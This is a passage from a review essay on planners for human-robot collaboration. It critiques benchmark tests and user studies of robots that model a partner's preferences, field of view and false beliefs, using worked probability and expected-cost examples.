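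The paper gives times in units of 10⁵ milliseconds, or 100 seconds. An entry of 5.906 is therefore 591 seconds, or just under ten minutes. Converted to ordinary units, the results are:

| Problem | Robot's maximum unseen actions ($K$) | States explored | Most worlds in one state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cubes, transparent boxes | 2 | 218 | 4 | 9 seconds |
| 2 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 236 | 4 | 14 seconds |
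| 3 cubes, transparent boxes | 2 | 1,643 | 7 | 9.8 minutes |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 2,003 | 7 | 16.4 minutes |
| 3 cubes, transparent boxes | 4 | 4,107 | 14 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 4 | 5,607 | 14 | 3.5 hours |
| Dinner | 2 | 603 | 3 | 38 seconds |
| Dinner | 3 | 1,054 | 4 | 2.5 minutes |
| Dinner | 4 | 1,800 | 5 | 8.8 minutes |

With three cubes and transparent boxes, raising $K$ from two to four multiplied the number of explored states by 2.5 but the planning time by 17. Each state took almost seven times as long to process, 2.4 seconds instead of 0.36. One likely reason is that a state can now contain up to 14 possible worlds instead of 7, and the planner has to work out the agents' next actions in each. The theoretical bound $O(b\times m^K)$ covers only the number of states, so it doesn't account for most of this slowdown.

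In the dinner task, each extra unseen action multiplied the planning time by nearly four. If that continued, planning with six unseen actions would take about two hours. Shekhar and colleagues wrote the planner in Python. A faster implementation could shorten these times, but the growth would remain unless the algorithm also changed.

Opaque boxes, which make the robot or the person speak, increased planning time by between a quarter and two-thirds. The resulting policies were small; the three-cube policies for $K=4$ have only five branches each, after about three hours of search. Since the planner finishes before the task begins, such a long search might be acceptable for a job that a workshop repeats every day, but not when someone wants a robot's help right away, for example with dinner.

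Shekhar and colleagues knew of no standard planner to compare theirs with. They used the 2023 planner as a reference for behaviour but not for speed, because their planner represents much more about the person. According to the University of Toulouse project summary, preliminary tests produced "more natural and efficient robotic behaviors". The published results on nine problems measure search effort, so they can't show whether the robot's behaviour is more natural or efficient.

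### The test and the planner share one model

The experiment checks each plan against the same task network and rules that the planner used to predict the person, so a success rate of 100% means that every plan was legal in the model that produced it. The modelled cook never forgets what it has just seen, so the test can't show whether real cooks often forget.

Given the 2023 completeness proof, a lower score would have meant a bug in the software, a problem with no solution or a mistake in the proof.

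Tests outside Toulouse have similar weaknesses. In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zhang and Williams (2023) tested EPike, a planner for partners who disagree about which plans are feasible. In their example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person fetches coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may not know this. The robot can explain the rule, announce what it intends, ask a question, or wait to see which drink the person picks.

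Zhang and Williams compared EPike with Pike, which assumes that all agents share the same beliefs about the task. They wrote their own version of Pike by simplifying EPike, so the new planner was again compared with a related one that lacked the ability being tested. They paired each planner with a copy of itself on breakfast tasks, word puzzles, search-and-rescue missions and randomly generated tasks. In the random tasks, the agents disagreed about up to three constraints. EPike failed less often than Pike at every time limit, and it succeeded more often if it had enough time to plan. Its planning time rose sharply with the number of disagreements.

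This test was harder than the Toulouse ones in two respects. The agents carried out the tasks step by step, each acting on its own beliefs, so one could do something the other did not expect. Zhang and Williams also counted a third outcome besides success and failure, in which the task hangs because neither agent acts. Sometimes this happened because EPike had run out of planning time. It could also happen because EPike wrongly expected its partner to act, even though the partner was a copy of itself and so presumably easier to predict than a real person.

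### What a fairer test would need

The simplest improvement would be to use one program to plan and another to simulate the person. Several recent simulations do part of this. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026), a simulated person attempts 11 cooking and cleaning tasks and sometimes fails, for instance by not using enough force to lift something. The robot isn't given the probabilities of these failures, so it estimates them from ten trials of each task and refines the estimates as it works.

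*A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (2025) changes the simulated person's behaviour instead. The robot chooses the order of its jobs while a person's arms move in the same workspace. The arms first follow a Gaussian distribution, then move at random across the whole workspace. After the change, a robot with a fixed job order performed worse, while the learned planner maintained its performance.

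Neither experiment changes what the person believes or decides, which HATP/EHDA has to predict. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to doing this for decisions. Its robot isn't given the person's objective, so it plans using a probability distribution over several possible objectives, each of which leads to different behaviour. An experimenter could draw simulated cooks from a similar distribution without giving the planner the chosen cook's objective. The Toulouse group's later simulations with wrongly estimated preferences are a step towards this.

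For beliefs, the simulated cook should sometimes miss an action while standing in the same room, ignore a message, or forget what the robot said. Small error rates could matter a good deal. If a plan relies on the cook noticing three of the robot's actions, and the cook independently misses each one with a probability of 10%, the chance of noticing all three is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. In the other 27% of runs, the cook would have a false belief that the planner doesn't know about. Some of these runs would still end well, because the cook might ask or taste the water, and the experiment would show how many.

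Outside planners to compare against are harder to find, because few address quite the same problem. EPike assumes that both agents observe every action, so it can't represent a robot that salts the water while the cook is away. The planner that Bolander and colleagues put on the Pepper robot can't represent a cook who is mistaken. General-purpose epistemic planners exist, and *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses neural networks to guide their search, but someone would first have to translate the pasta task into a form they accept.

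Simpler competitors need no translation. One robot could say nothing, another could report everything the cook missed, and a third could react to false beliefs during the task, as Devin's does. The third would be the most informative, because if it did as well as the 2023 planner with a forgetful cook, there would be less reason to plan ahead. All of the robots would have to work with the same simulated cooks, and the experimenter would score each robot on finished meals, wasted actions, waiting time and the number of facts spoken.

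The tasks also need to be larger. Longer recipes, more rooms and repeated absences would show where each planner stops being usable, whereas more starting points for the same pasta recipe would add little. Cirillo and colleagues set a precedent in 2009 with tests that varied the person's agendas. A fixed time limit, like those Zhang and Williams used, would also show when a planner that is complete in theory has no plan by the time the cook wants to start.

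## A controlled user study: robots that follow the person against robots that take the lead

HATP/EHDA makes the robot and the person take turns. *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action* (Favier and Alami, 2024) presents a planner that lets the robot and the person act at the same time. Favier and Alami used it to compare a robot that adapts to the person's decisions with one that makes the decisions and leaves the person to adapt. Twenty-five people worked with a simulated robot in the study.

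### Why turn-taking breaks down

Suppose a robot and a person are arranging coloured cubes, and both can reach a yellow cube. Under a turn-taking policy, the robot might take the red cube if the person has taken the yellow one, and otherwise take the yellow one itself. This works as long as the robot sees the person's choice before it moves. If both move at once, the robot has to guess, and it may reach for the yellow cube just as the person does. The robot could wait for the person to commit, but neither will move if the person is considerately waiting for the robot.

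Favier and colleagues require agents acting together to avoid direct conflicts, such as picking up the same object, and require one agent to comply with the other's choice. They add that it can be wise to rule out conflicts even if the task then takes longer.

### Who starts, and who complies

Favier and Alami describe the interaction with two automata, one for each agent. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving from one to another. At each step of the task, the person has three options:

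| The person's choice | The robot's response |
|---|---|
| Start acting | Acts in parallel, in a way that fits the person's action |
| Let the robot start | Begins an action, and the person fits in with it |
| Pass | Acts alone |

The robot moves first only when the person lets it. The person's automaton synchronizes the person with the robot but doesn't determine which actions they choose. The robot's automaton carries out its policy and adapts to the person's decision.

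For this to work, each agent has to know what the other has decided. The model therefore includes verbal and non-verbal signals, and perception phases that the agents use to synchronise. In his 2023 talk, Favier explicitly assumes that people use social signals to share their decisions and intentions. Robots usually rely on a model like this only while carrying out a task, but Favier and Alami also use a simplified version during planning so that the robot can anticipate when it will have to coordinate.

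### From pairs of actions to a policy

The planner looks two moves ahead, one for each agent, and combines them into a pair of simultaneous actions. It also adds passive actions, so one agent can work while the other does nothing. Favier and Alami's earlier workshop paper, *Planning Concurrent Actions and Decisions in Human-Robot Joint Action Context* (2024), describes the result as a policy that gives the robot an action to perform in parallel with each action the person might take. The policy is a function $\pi(s,a^h)=a^r$, where $s$ is the current state, $a^h$ is the person's action and $a^r$ is the robot's.

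Many sequences of pairs lead to the same arrangement of cubes, so the planner merges similar states. This turns the search tree into a directed acyclic graph, in which paths can rejoin but never loop back. For example, ten cubes that can be placed in any order allow 3,628,800 orders, but only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of cubes already in place.

To choose among the possible plans, the planner computes four general measures for each:

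- human effort, the summed cost of the person's actions
- the time until the person is free, meaning the step after which they can stay passive
- completion time, the step at which the whole task is finished
- total effort, the summed cost of both agents' actions

For the cubes it adds a fifth, the number of steps the person spends passively holding a cube. A preference is an order of priority among these measures. Favier and colleagues use three such orders in their simulations:

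| Priority | Finish the task early | Be free early | Do the least work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completion time | Time until free | Human effort |
| 2 | Total effort | Completion time | Time until free |
| 3 | Human effort | Human effort | Total effort |
| 4 | Time until free | Total effort | Completion time |
| 5 | Passive while holding | Passive while holding | Passive while holding |

The planner compares two plans on the first measure and moves to the next only if they tie. If $m_1,\dots,m_5$ are the measures in order of priority, and lower is better, plan $P$ beats plan $Q$ when

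$$m_k(P)<m_k(Q)\quad\text{for the first } k \text{ where } m_k(P)\neq m_k(Q).$$

An invented task shows how this works. Four cubes have to go in a row, in any order. Only the robot can reach the red and green cubes, only the person can reach the white one, and both can reach the yellow one. Each cube takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down, and every action costs 1 and lasts one step. The agents can either take two cubes each, or the robot can take the yellow cube as well as its own two:

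| Measure | Two cubes each | Robot takes the yellow cube |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 4 | 6 |
| Time until the person is free | 4 | 2 |
| Human effort | 4 | 2 |
| Total effort | 8 | 8 |

The first plan is better for someone who wants to finish the task early (4 against 6), and the second for someone who wants to be free early (2 against 4). The robot has to act right away on its estimate of which the person prefers. When the person starts with the white cube, the robot should take the red one if it estimates that they want to finish the task early, and the yellow one if it estimates that they want to be free early.

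A strict order of priority is easy to specify but allows no trade-offs. If someone wants to be free early, the planner would save them one step even if that made the task a hundred steps longer. The five measures also omit much that people might care about, such as which jobs they enjoy. HATP's original action costs could at least represent a dislike of a particular job.

### Stacking blocks in simulation

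Favier and Alami first tested the planner on BlocksWorld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks into a target pattern. In their version, each agent can reach the blocks on its own side of the table and in the centre, and the robot has to open a box to get a blue block. The simulated person's policy is based on the person's exact preferences, while the robot's policy uses an estimate of those preferences. The experimenters can therefore give the robot a wrong estimate, which the group's earlier tests of false beliefs did not allow.

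The three preferences produced different behaviour. A simulated person who wanted to do the least work placed only a pink bar. One who wanted to be free early also placed a yellow cube, so being free early can mean doing more work. One who wanted to finish the task early worked in parallel with the robot. These runs show that the preference orders have the intended effects, but the simulated person is built from the planner's own task model, so the robot can fail to anticipate only their preferences.

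### The study with 25 people

For the user study, the researchers built an interactive simulator in which participants worked with the robot in real time. The simulator emulated the signals and perception phases, logged what happened, and could run the robot under two regimes. In the human-first regime, the robot followed the joint-action model and complied with the participant's decisions. In the robot-first regime, the robot always took the initiative and forced the participant to comply.

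Each scenario gave the participant one of two preferences, finishing the task early or being free early, and gave the robot a right or wrong estimate of it. The researchers used three combinations of preference and estimate, and ran each under both regimes to make six scenarios:

| Pair | Participant's preference | Robot's estimate | Objective result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finish the task early | Right | No significant difference, robot-first slightly better |
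| B | Finish the task early | Wrong | Robot-first took significantly longer |
| C | Be free early | Wrong | Robot-first kept the participant busy significantly longer |

In pair B, the human-first robot did almost as well as it had with a correct estimate. The ratings followed the same pattern and were lowest in the two scenarios that combined a robot-first regime with a wrong estimate. In those two scenarios, participants found the interaction significantly less positive, the collaboration less adaptive and efficient, and the robot's actions less appropriate and accommodating. The researchers analysed the ratings with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the same people's answers across conditions. Favier and colleagues' slides show which differences were significant but not how large they were.

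The four-cube example suggests why a wrong estimate does so little harm in the human-first regime. Suppose the participant wants to finish early, but the robot thinks they want to leave. In the robot-first regime, the robot takes the yellow cube and the task lasts six steps instead of four. If the human goes first, the participant can take the yellow cube before the robot starts on its own cubes, and the task still takes four steps.

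If the participant wants to leave early but the robot thinks they want to finish the task quickly, the robot-first robot leaves the yellow cube for them, so they are busy for four steps instead of two. A human-first robot lets them place the white cube and pass, and places the yellow one itself.

Favier and Alami report in their abstract that participants appreciated the human-first approach significantly more than the baseline and that it better satisfied their preferences. Favier draws a similar conclusion in his thesis. But the advantage on the objective measures comes from pairs B and C, and the robot's estimate is wrong in both. If two of the three pairs had used correct estimates, the two robots' results would have been closer.

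The study left out the fourth combination of preference and estimate, in which the participant wanted to be free early and the robot knew it. It therefore can't show whether a robot that leads does equally well with someone who would rather leave. The result could easily go either way, though a robot that knew this preference would take on the extra work unasked, which might please such a person more than having to pass at every step.

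The non-significant result in pair A is also weaker than it may look. If 25 people each try two conditions, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about

$$\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{25}}=0.56$$

standard deviations of the individual differences. A smaller advantage for either regime would often go unnoticed. The robot-first regime may really be a little faster when the robot understands the person, perhaps because nobody has to stop and decide who goes first.

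### What the simulator leaves out

The scenario assigned participants their preferences, which may not have been their own. A participant told to finish early can check whether the robot is helping, but may not mind much if it isn't. Real preferences can be weaker, and people may change them halfway through a task. The planner can update its estimate of a person's preferences during the task, but it still needs a way to obtain a good estimate. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this problem with people who assemble pizzas alongside a robot. They treat people's actions as implicit feedback about how those people want to collaborate, and combine it with explicit feedback from button presses.

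Signals are also much clearer in a simulator than at a real table, where a person reaching towards a cube may be about to take it or may only be moving it out of the way. If the robot misreads a pass as a request to wait, it can't comply with the person's decision, and the human-first regime loses some of its advantage. The robot-first regime depends less on reading such signals, so the simulator probably favours the human-first regime.

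The model assumes that every action takes the same time, but many robot arms are slower than a person at moving small objects. If the robot takes six seconds to place a cube and the person takes two, synchronising after every step leaves the person idle for four of every six seconds. *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* avoids this assumption by modelling teamwork as a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can last different lengths of time. Its robot also learns the person's preferences during the task. Favier and colleagues list modelling time explicitly and allowing several actions in one step as possible future work.

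The baseline is also extreme, because in the robot-first regime the robot never gives way, even when the participant's behaviour makes it obvious that its estimate is wrong. A human colleague who takes the lead will usually notice if someone keeps reaching for a different cube, and give way. The study therefore shows that a robot with a wrong estimate shouldn't insist on its own plan, but not that the person should always go first. A more competitive baseline would be a robot that starts with its own plan and switches to following the person after the first sign of disagreement. Favier and colleagues suggest switching between the regimes as future work.

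### A similar comparison with a real arm

Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, ran a comparable experiment with a physical robot. Fourteen students and staff at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa worked opposite a robot arm to assemble two figures, a person and a tree, from 14 flat coloured pieces. In one condition, participants could place any available piece whenever they liked, and the robot chose its own work to fit theirs. In the other, a screen showed which pieces were assigned to the participant and which to the robot, and participants had to follow those assignments. Everyone tried both conditions, in random order.

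The robot in this experiment doesn't search through future plans. It gives each remaining activity $i$ a cost by multiplying several factors,

$$c_i=\prod_{m=1}^{M}c_i^m,$$

and picks the activity with the lowest cost above zero. A factor of zero blocks an activity, for instance because another piece has to go down first. In the free condition, participants could also make spoken requests, which a language model turned into factors. An activity that the person wants the robot to do gets 0.01, and one that they want to do themselves gets 100. Another factor makes pieces near the person's hand more expensive, so the robot tends to take those farther away.

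Participants finished significantly faster and spent significantly less time idle when they could choose freely (both $p<0.001$). They also reported less frustration and found the robot more predictable (both $p<0.01$). Their mental demand was slightly higher, but not significantly ($p=0.52$). One participant preferred the assigned condition, trusting that the robot was optimising the work even though they didn't understand how. Another liked both conditions equally.

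The conditions differed in more than freedom to choose. Spoken requests influenced the robot only in the free condition, which probably explains part of the difference in predictability. The gain in speed may also have come simply from people placing more of the pieces. Merlo and colleagues note that the robot set the pace in the assigned condition, and that the task ended after a fixed number of robot actions. Suppose the arm takes three times as long as a person to place a piece. If each places seven of the 14, the job takes as long as 21 human placements. If the person places 11 while the robot places three, it takes as long as 11. A free participant can place the extra pieces without any planning, but a leading robot could match this if it knew how fast each of them was and divided the pieces accordingly.

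This might also explain why the Toulouse study found no speed advantage for the human-first regime when the robot's estimate was correct. When all actions take equally long, an even split is already the fastest way to place the cubes, so the participant can't speed up the task by placing more of them.

The experiment also shows how hard it is for a robot to follow a real person. In a pilot with seven pieces, the camera system tracked the pieces and one hand about seven times per second. With 14 pieces it became too slow, so in the main study it tracked only the hand, and the robot relied on the experimenter to recognise the participants' actions.

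### When a robot should lead

The Toulouse regimes are the two extremes of how much a robot can lead. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) treats collaboration as a game between a robot and a person, and criticises most existing game-based solutions for constraining one of them too much. A robot that always follows may waste what it knows about the task, but the person has to deal with the robot's mistakes if it always leads.

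Whether leading is worthwhile depends on how often the robot misjudges the person. Suppose leading saves half a step when its estimate is right, because nobody hesitates, and costs two steps when it is wrong, as in the four-cube example. If $q$ is the probability of a wrong estimate, leading saves time on average when

$$0.5\,(1-q)>2q,$$

which means when $q$ is below 20%. The half step is invented, since the slides give no size for the robot-first advantage in pair A. But the calculation shows what an experiment would have to measure, namely the gain from leading with a right estimate, the loss with a wrong one, and how often each occurs. By choosing in advance when the robot would be wrong, the Toulouse study left the last of these open.

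People also differ in how much they want to lead. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) found relationships between participants' leading and following styles and their collaboration with an autonomous robot, and argues that these justify further study. A robot could try to learn a person's preference during the task. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot estimates how adaptable a person is from their responses to its actions, then guides people who adapt and gives way to those who insist, to keep their trust.

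In the first user study for *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024), most participants did not prefer a robot that took control. The researchers then simulated users who became less compliant when the robot took over too often and more compliant when it explained itself. If real people behave this way, a robot should take control only for decisions that matter and explain why it is doing so.

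A robot can also lead by choosing when to help, without choosing what the person does. *Initiative in Robot Assistance* compares three robots that helped 18 people prepare trays. One helped when the person asked, one when it detected that they needed help, and one whenever it could. People collaborated best with the third, which suggests that they can welcome initiative from a robot that doesn't take away their choices. The robot-first robot in Toulouse combined initiative with compulsion, so that study can't separate their effects.

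A robot has more reason to lead when it is better at the task or knows something the person doesn't. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) pairs four AI models with people in a maze. The models that performed better alone involved their human partners more selectively. In the pasta example, a robot that complied with every decision would let the cook salt the water a second time. If the robot instead told the cook that the water was already salted, it would be taking initiative but leaving the decision to them.

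## User studies of planners that model what a partner sees and knows

A robot can warn a cook about the salt at the right moment only if it knows that the cook missed it. The 25-person study in Toulouse varied whether the robot understood what people wanted, but not whether it understood what they knew. Other groups have studied people working with robots that track a partner's knowledge, using either a physical robot or a figure on a screen.

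### Sorting cubes with a physical robot

In *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*, Devin and Alami (2016) built a robot that speaks only when its partner doesn't know something and this could disrupt their shared plan. Devin later tested a fuller version of the system with 21 people, using a PR2, a human-sized robot with two arms and a wheeled base.

The robot and the participant had to scan coloured cubes and store each one in a box of the same colour. Only the robot could scan, which it did by turning its head towards a cube and switching on a red light. Only the robot could store blue cubes, only the participant could store green ones, and either could store red ones. The participant's cubes and boxes were in another room, so the participant could miss a scan while there. Scanned and unscanned cubes looked the same.

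Each participant worked with four versions of the robot, in random order:

| Robot | Who stores the red cubes | What the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| Older, quiet | Fixed in the plan | Nothing, unless the task is stuck |
| Older, talkative | Fixed in the plan | Whose turn it is, what it is about to do, and every action the participant missed |
| Newer, negotiating | Left open | Missed actions that matter, and a question when either could store a cube |
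| Newer, adapting | Left open | Missed actions that matter |

Devin first ran all four robots with simulated partners, some obliging and some stubborn. The talkative robot spoke 21 to 25 times per task on average, depending on the partner, and the newer robots only about two or three times. Robot and partner clashed when both went for the same job or each left it to the other. The newer robots had about one clash every two tasks, compared with one to three per task for the talkative robot and two to four for the quiet one.

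Real people behaved differently from the simulated ones. In pre-tests, some stayed in front of the robot whenever there was a cube to scan and hurried through their trips to the other room, so they missed nothing. To make sure that everyone missed something, the experimenter called participants away partway through to build a Lego model. The pre-test behaviour poses a difficulty for planners that predict false beliefs from absences, because people who care about a task can keep themselves informed. If a planner's model of a person never lingers to watch, the planner will overestimate how much a real person needs to be told.

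After each round, participants filled in a six-part questionnaire. Devin compared the average score of the two newer robots with that of the two older ones. The newer robots did better overall ($p=0.001$) and on five of the six parts, most clearly on whether the robot chose the right actions at the right time ($p=0.004$). They showed no clear improvement on speech ($p=0.31$), the part that belief tracking should have improved most.

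Averaging obscures some of the results. On speech, the negotiating robot scored significantly higher than the quiet and adapting robots, but not significantly higher than the talkative one. Some participants felt stressed and found constant talk comforting because they didn't have to make decisions or interpret the robot's actions. They added that the talk would soon become annoying, which a single session can't measure.

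Unlike the older robots, the newer ones tracked beliefs and left the red cubes open. The high score for choice of actions fits the second change better. Devin collected only questionnaire answers from the participants, so we don't know whether they finished sooner or made fewer mistakes. She suspects that newcomers are simply happy to play with a robot, especially one that always finishes the task.

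### Guessing the next subtask from a person's movements

Devin's robot keeps one estimate of its partner and treats it as correct until something goes wrong. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) instead has the robot weigh several possibilities, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the robot can't observe part of the state. In the paper's simulated kitchen, the robot can see where the cook is standing and what they are holding, but not which subtask they plan to do next.

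The robot therefore holds a probability $b(g)$ for each possible subtask $g$. When it observes something new, $o$, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(g)=\frac{P(o\mid g)\,b(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(o\mid g')\,b(g')}$$

This simple form assumes that the cook sticks to one subtask between observations. Otherwise, the robot first has to allow for the chance that the cook has switched subtasks.

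Suppose the cook will either fetch a clean plate, with a probability of 0.6, or take the steak off the grill, with a probability of 0.4. They then take a step towards the grill. Someone going for the steak would take that step 80% of the time, and someone going for a plate 20% of the time, perhaps to get round an obstacle. The new probability that they want the steak is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.4}{0.8\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.6}=\frac{0.32}{0.44}\approx 0.73.$$

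A second step in the same direction raises it to about 0.91.

These numbers can change what the robot does. For example, suppose the robot can either chop an onion, which costs 7 whatever the cook does, or fetch the plate. Fetching the plate costs 4 if the cook goes for the steak, but 10 if they both go for the plate and one has to turn back. Before the cook moves, fetching the plate has an expected cost of $0.4\times 4+0.6\times 10=7.6$, so the robot should chop the onion. After the cook takes one step towards the grill, the expected cost falls to about 5.6, so the robot should fetch the plate. HATP/EHDA would give the cook's two options equal weight.

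The method needs a list of subtasks and a good idea of how people move during each one. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, instead have the robot respond when a teammate does something unexpected. The robot simulates several hypothetical models of the teammate, with different knowledge and beliefs, to find the most likely cause.

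### Staying where the person can see

In the planner by Hsu and colleagues, the likely subtasks also depend on what the cook has seen. The robot gives the modelled cook a field of view of 120 degrees. The modelled cook learns about an object after it has been in view for three time steps, and then remembers it as they last saw it. If they look where the object was and it is gone, they stop believing it is there.

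These rules cover a cook with their back to the stove and a cook who notices that something is missing. The 2023 Toulouse planner cannot handle either case.

A cook who doesn't know that the plate is clean won't plan to put a steak on it. The robot never speaks, but it can change what the cook does next by carrying the plate past them on its way somewhere else, so that they see it.

The state now contains a second copy of the kitchen, as the cook believes it to be, which makes an exact search too slow. The planner takes a shortcut at each step:

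1. It tries each of its six actions: moving in one of four directions, staying put, or using an object.
2. It follows each action with short random sequences of moves, to find out whether any of them would change what the cook knows.
3. It strips the resulting states down to essentials, such as the grill, the sink, the chopping board and the cook's subtask.
4. It looks ahead through these simplified states, counting 10 points for washed plates and 100 for a delivered steak, minus the steps walked.

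In the last two stages, the planner assumes that the cook knows everything from then on. It can therefore account for the benefit of correcting the cook's knowledge now, but it can't predict a misunderstanding that will arise three subtasks later. HATP/EHDA's successors can, because they search the whole task before it starts.

Hsu and colleagues first compared their robot, which models the cook's field of view, with a baseline that runs the same planner but assumes the cook sees everything. In 60 simulated runs per robot, across six kitchen layouts, the field-of-view robot's team needed 152.1 actions on average, about 8% fewer than the baseline team's 165.1. The simulated cook followed the rules that the field-of-view robot was built to expect.

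Then 27 people worked with both robots on a screen, in two of the kitchens. Everything outside the participant's field of view was black. Participants chose their next subtask and the computer walked their character there by the shortest path, so the robot could predict their movements unusually well. They could also interrupt a subtask, for example to put down meat after finding the grill full.

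| Kitchen | Gap between the participant's knowledge and the truth | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ∩-shaped | Smaller with the field-of-view robot ($p=0.015$) | Fewer with the field-of-view robot ($p=0.012$) |
| Central island | No significant difference ($p=0.82$) | No significant difference ($p=0.64$) |

Hsu and colleagues attribute the null result to the kitchen's layout. Someone delivering a dish to the island counter can see the whole kitchen, so the robot has little to add. If this explanation is right, the planner is useful mainly in rooms where people spend a lot of time facing a wall.

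The interruptions are better evidence than the knowledge gap because they record what participants did. The software inferred what participants knew from what had been in view, rather than asking them, and it used much the same rule that the robot plans with. In the ∩-shaped kitchen, the choice of robot explained roughly 9% of the variation in interruptions, a modest effect. Hsu and colleagues report no completion times for the participants, so the 8% saving remains a simulation result. They also mention that some participants found the robot's movements confusing or inefficient. People may not understand why the robot takes a detour to be seen.

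They also rebuilt the kitchen in virtual reality, where the headset limits what people see, so no squares need to be blacked out. Expert users sat in a rotating chair and picked up, chopped and plated food with hand controllers. The field-of-view robot stood still long enough for the user to notice what it was holding, carried a finished dish the long way round the island, and waited for the user to turn round before taking the garnish. The baseline robot took the garnish while the user was facing away. This was a demonstration and did not measure what the users understood or how long they took.

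### Telling people that they are wrong

A partner learns slowly by watching a robot, and some facts can't be seen. If the robot can also talk, the planner by Zhang and Williams decides whether talking is worthwhile by scoring possible futures. A future scores 1 if the task succeeds, or at least hasn't failed within the next three physical actions, and 0 if it fails. The planner multiplies the score by 0.9 for each explanation or question and by 0.85 for each announcement of what the robot intends.

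In the example of the mug for coffee and the glass for juice, suppose the person doesn't know the rule and the robot has to fetch the container first. If it brings the mug and nobody speaks, the person is as likely to pour juice as coffee, so the expected score is 0.5. Explaining the rule beforehand scores 0.9 and announcing "coffee" scores 0.85, so the robot explains the rule. If the person can go first, the robot can wait for their choice and bring the matching container without speaking, which scores 1.

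Zhang and Williams tested this only with pairs of software agents. Their logic can represent a listener who doesn't believe an explanation, but the designer must specify in advance how each listener will react. The 2023 Toulouse planner assumes that people always believe the robot.

Two experiments by overlapping teams looked at how people take such corrections. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, built a robot that infers a person's beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ together from the robot's own actions $A$ and what the person observes, $O$:

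$$P(B,D\mid A,O)\propto P(A,O\mid B,D)\,P(B,D)$$

Inferring a person's goal and beliefs together helps because the same instruction can have different causes. Suppose someone wants a ball, but a teddy bear is now where the ball was. The robot says that the toys have moved and asks what to do. If the person sends the robot to the other spot, they probably believed what it said. If they tell the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, they may have changed their mind about the ball or may not have believed the robot. In a test run of the second case, the model used the earlier request to infer that the person still wanted the ball and falsely believed it hadn't moved.

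For the user study, 110 people each spent about ten minutes online with one of four versions of a simulated robot. Participants saw where the two toys were, fog then covered the room, and the toys swapped places. The robot asked which side to start on, and then did one of the following:

| What the robot took into account | What it did and said |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Went to the chosen side, said the toys had apparently moved, and asked which to pick up |
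| Beliefs only | Went to the first location, said the toys had apparently swapped, and picked up the one it found |
| Desires only | Went to the chosen side and said it was picking up the suggested object |
| Neither | Went to the side the participant had not chosen and said it was picking up the object |

Both robots that mentioned the swap scored significantly higher on transparency than both robots that didn't. Transparency combines three ratings: how well participants understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict it, and whether it behaved as they expected. Participants also credited the robot that considered beliefs and desires with more theory of mind than either robot that didn't mention the swap. The two robots that mentioned it did not differ significantly on either score, so considering desires as well as beliefs had no detectable benefit. The only significant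 difference in trust was between the robot that considered beliefs alone and the one that considered neither.

The sentences were scripted for each condition, so it is hard to credit the result to the model. One of the four questions about theory of mind asked how far the robot had helped participants understand changes in the environment. A robot that says the toys have moved will do well on that question whether or not it models the participant's beliefs. The robot that considered neither beliefs nor desires also asked for a preference and then ignored it, which would annoy most people.

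The other experiment used a physical robot, and its results were much less favourable. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues' *Can You Handle The Truth?* (2025) had 98 people work in person with Pepper, the humanoid that Bolander and colleagues also used. Participants watched the experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes. While they were outside filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. Participants then asked Pepper for the balls in a given order, and it pointed to a box each time. Pepper tried to correct 50 participants' false belief about where a ball was, and went along with the mistake for the other 48.

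Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted Pepper, how warm or competent they found it, or how much they thought it had considered their beliefs. Some participants said the correction had made them "surprised and suspicious", and others trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several wanted to know how the ball could have moved.

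The eight participants who accepted the correction rated Pepper higher on moral trust than the 42 who didn't. Hellou and colleagues suggest that successful correction may build trust, but it is at least as likely that more trusting participants were the ones who accepted it.

A low acceptance rate changes which plan is best. Suppose the penalty is 1 for sending a message, 3 for making the cook wait until they can watch, and 20 for oversalting the meal. If the planner's model assumes that the cook believes every message, the best plan is to speak, because 1 is less than 3. If the cook instead believes the message with probability $a$ and otherwise salts the water again, speaking has an expected penalty of $1+20(1-a)$, which is below 3 only if $a$ is above 0.9. At the 16% that Pepper achieved, the expected penalty would be nearly 18, so the robot should let the cook see it add the salt.

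The rate for salt would probably be much higher than 16%, though. Pepper contradicted what people had watched happen a few minutes earlier, and did so in a laboratory, where they could reasonably expect a robot to lie. A kitchen robot that says "I've added the salt" is reporting its own action, which also explains the change. Hellou and colleagues plan to try something similar by having the robot say that it saw the experimenter move the ball.

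### When the robot is the one that is mistaken

All these experiments assume that the robot knows the truth, but robots with cameras are often wrong, and the person may be the one who is right. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) let the robot and its user correct each other, using a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments.

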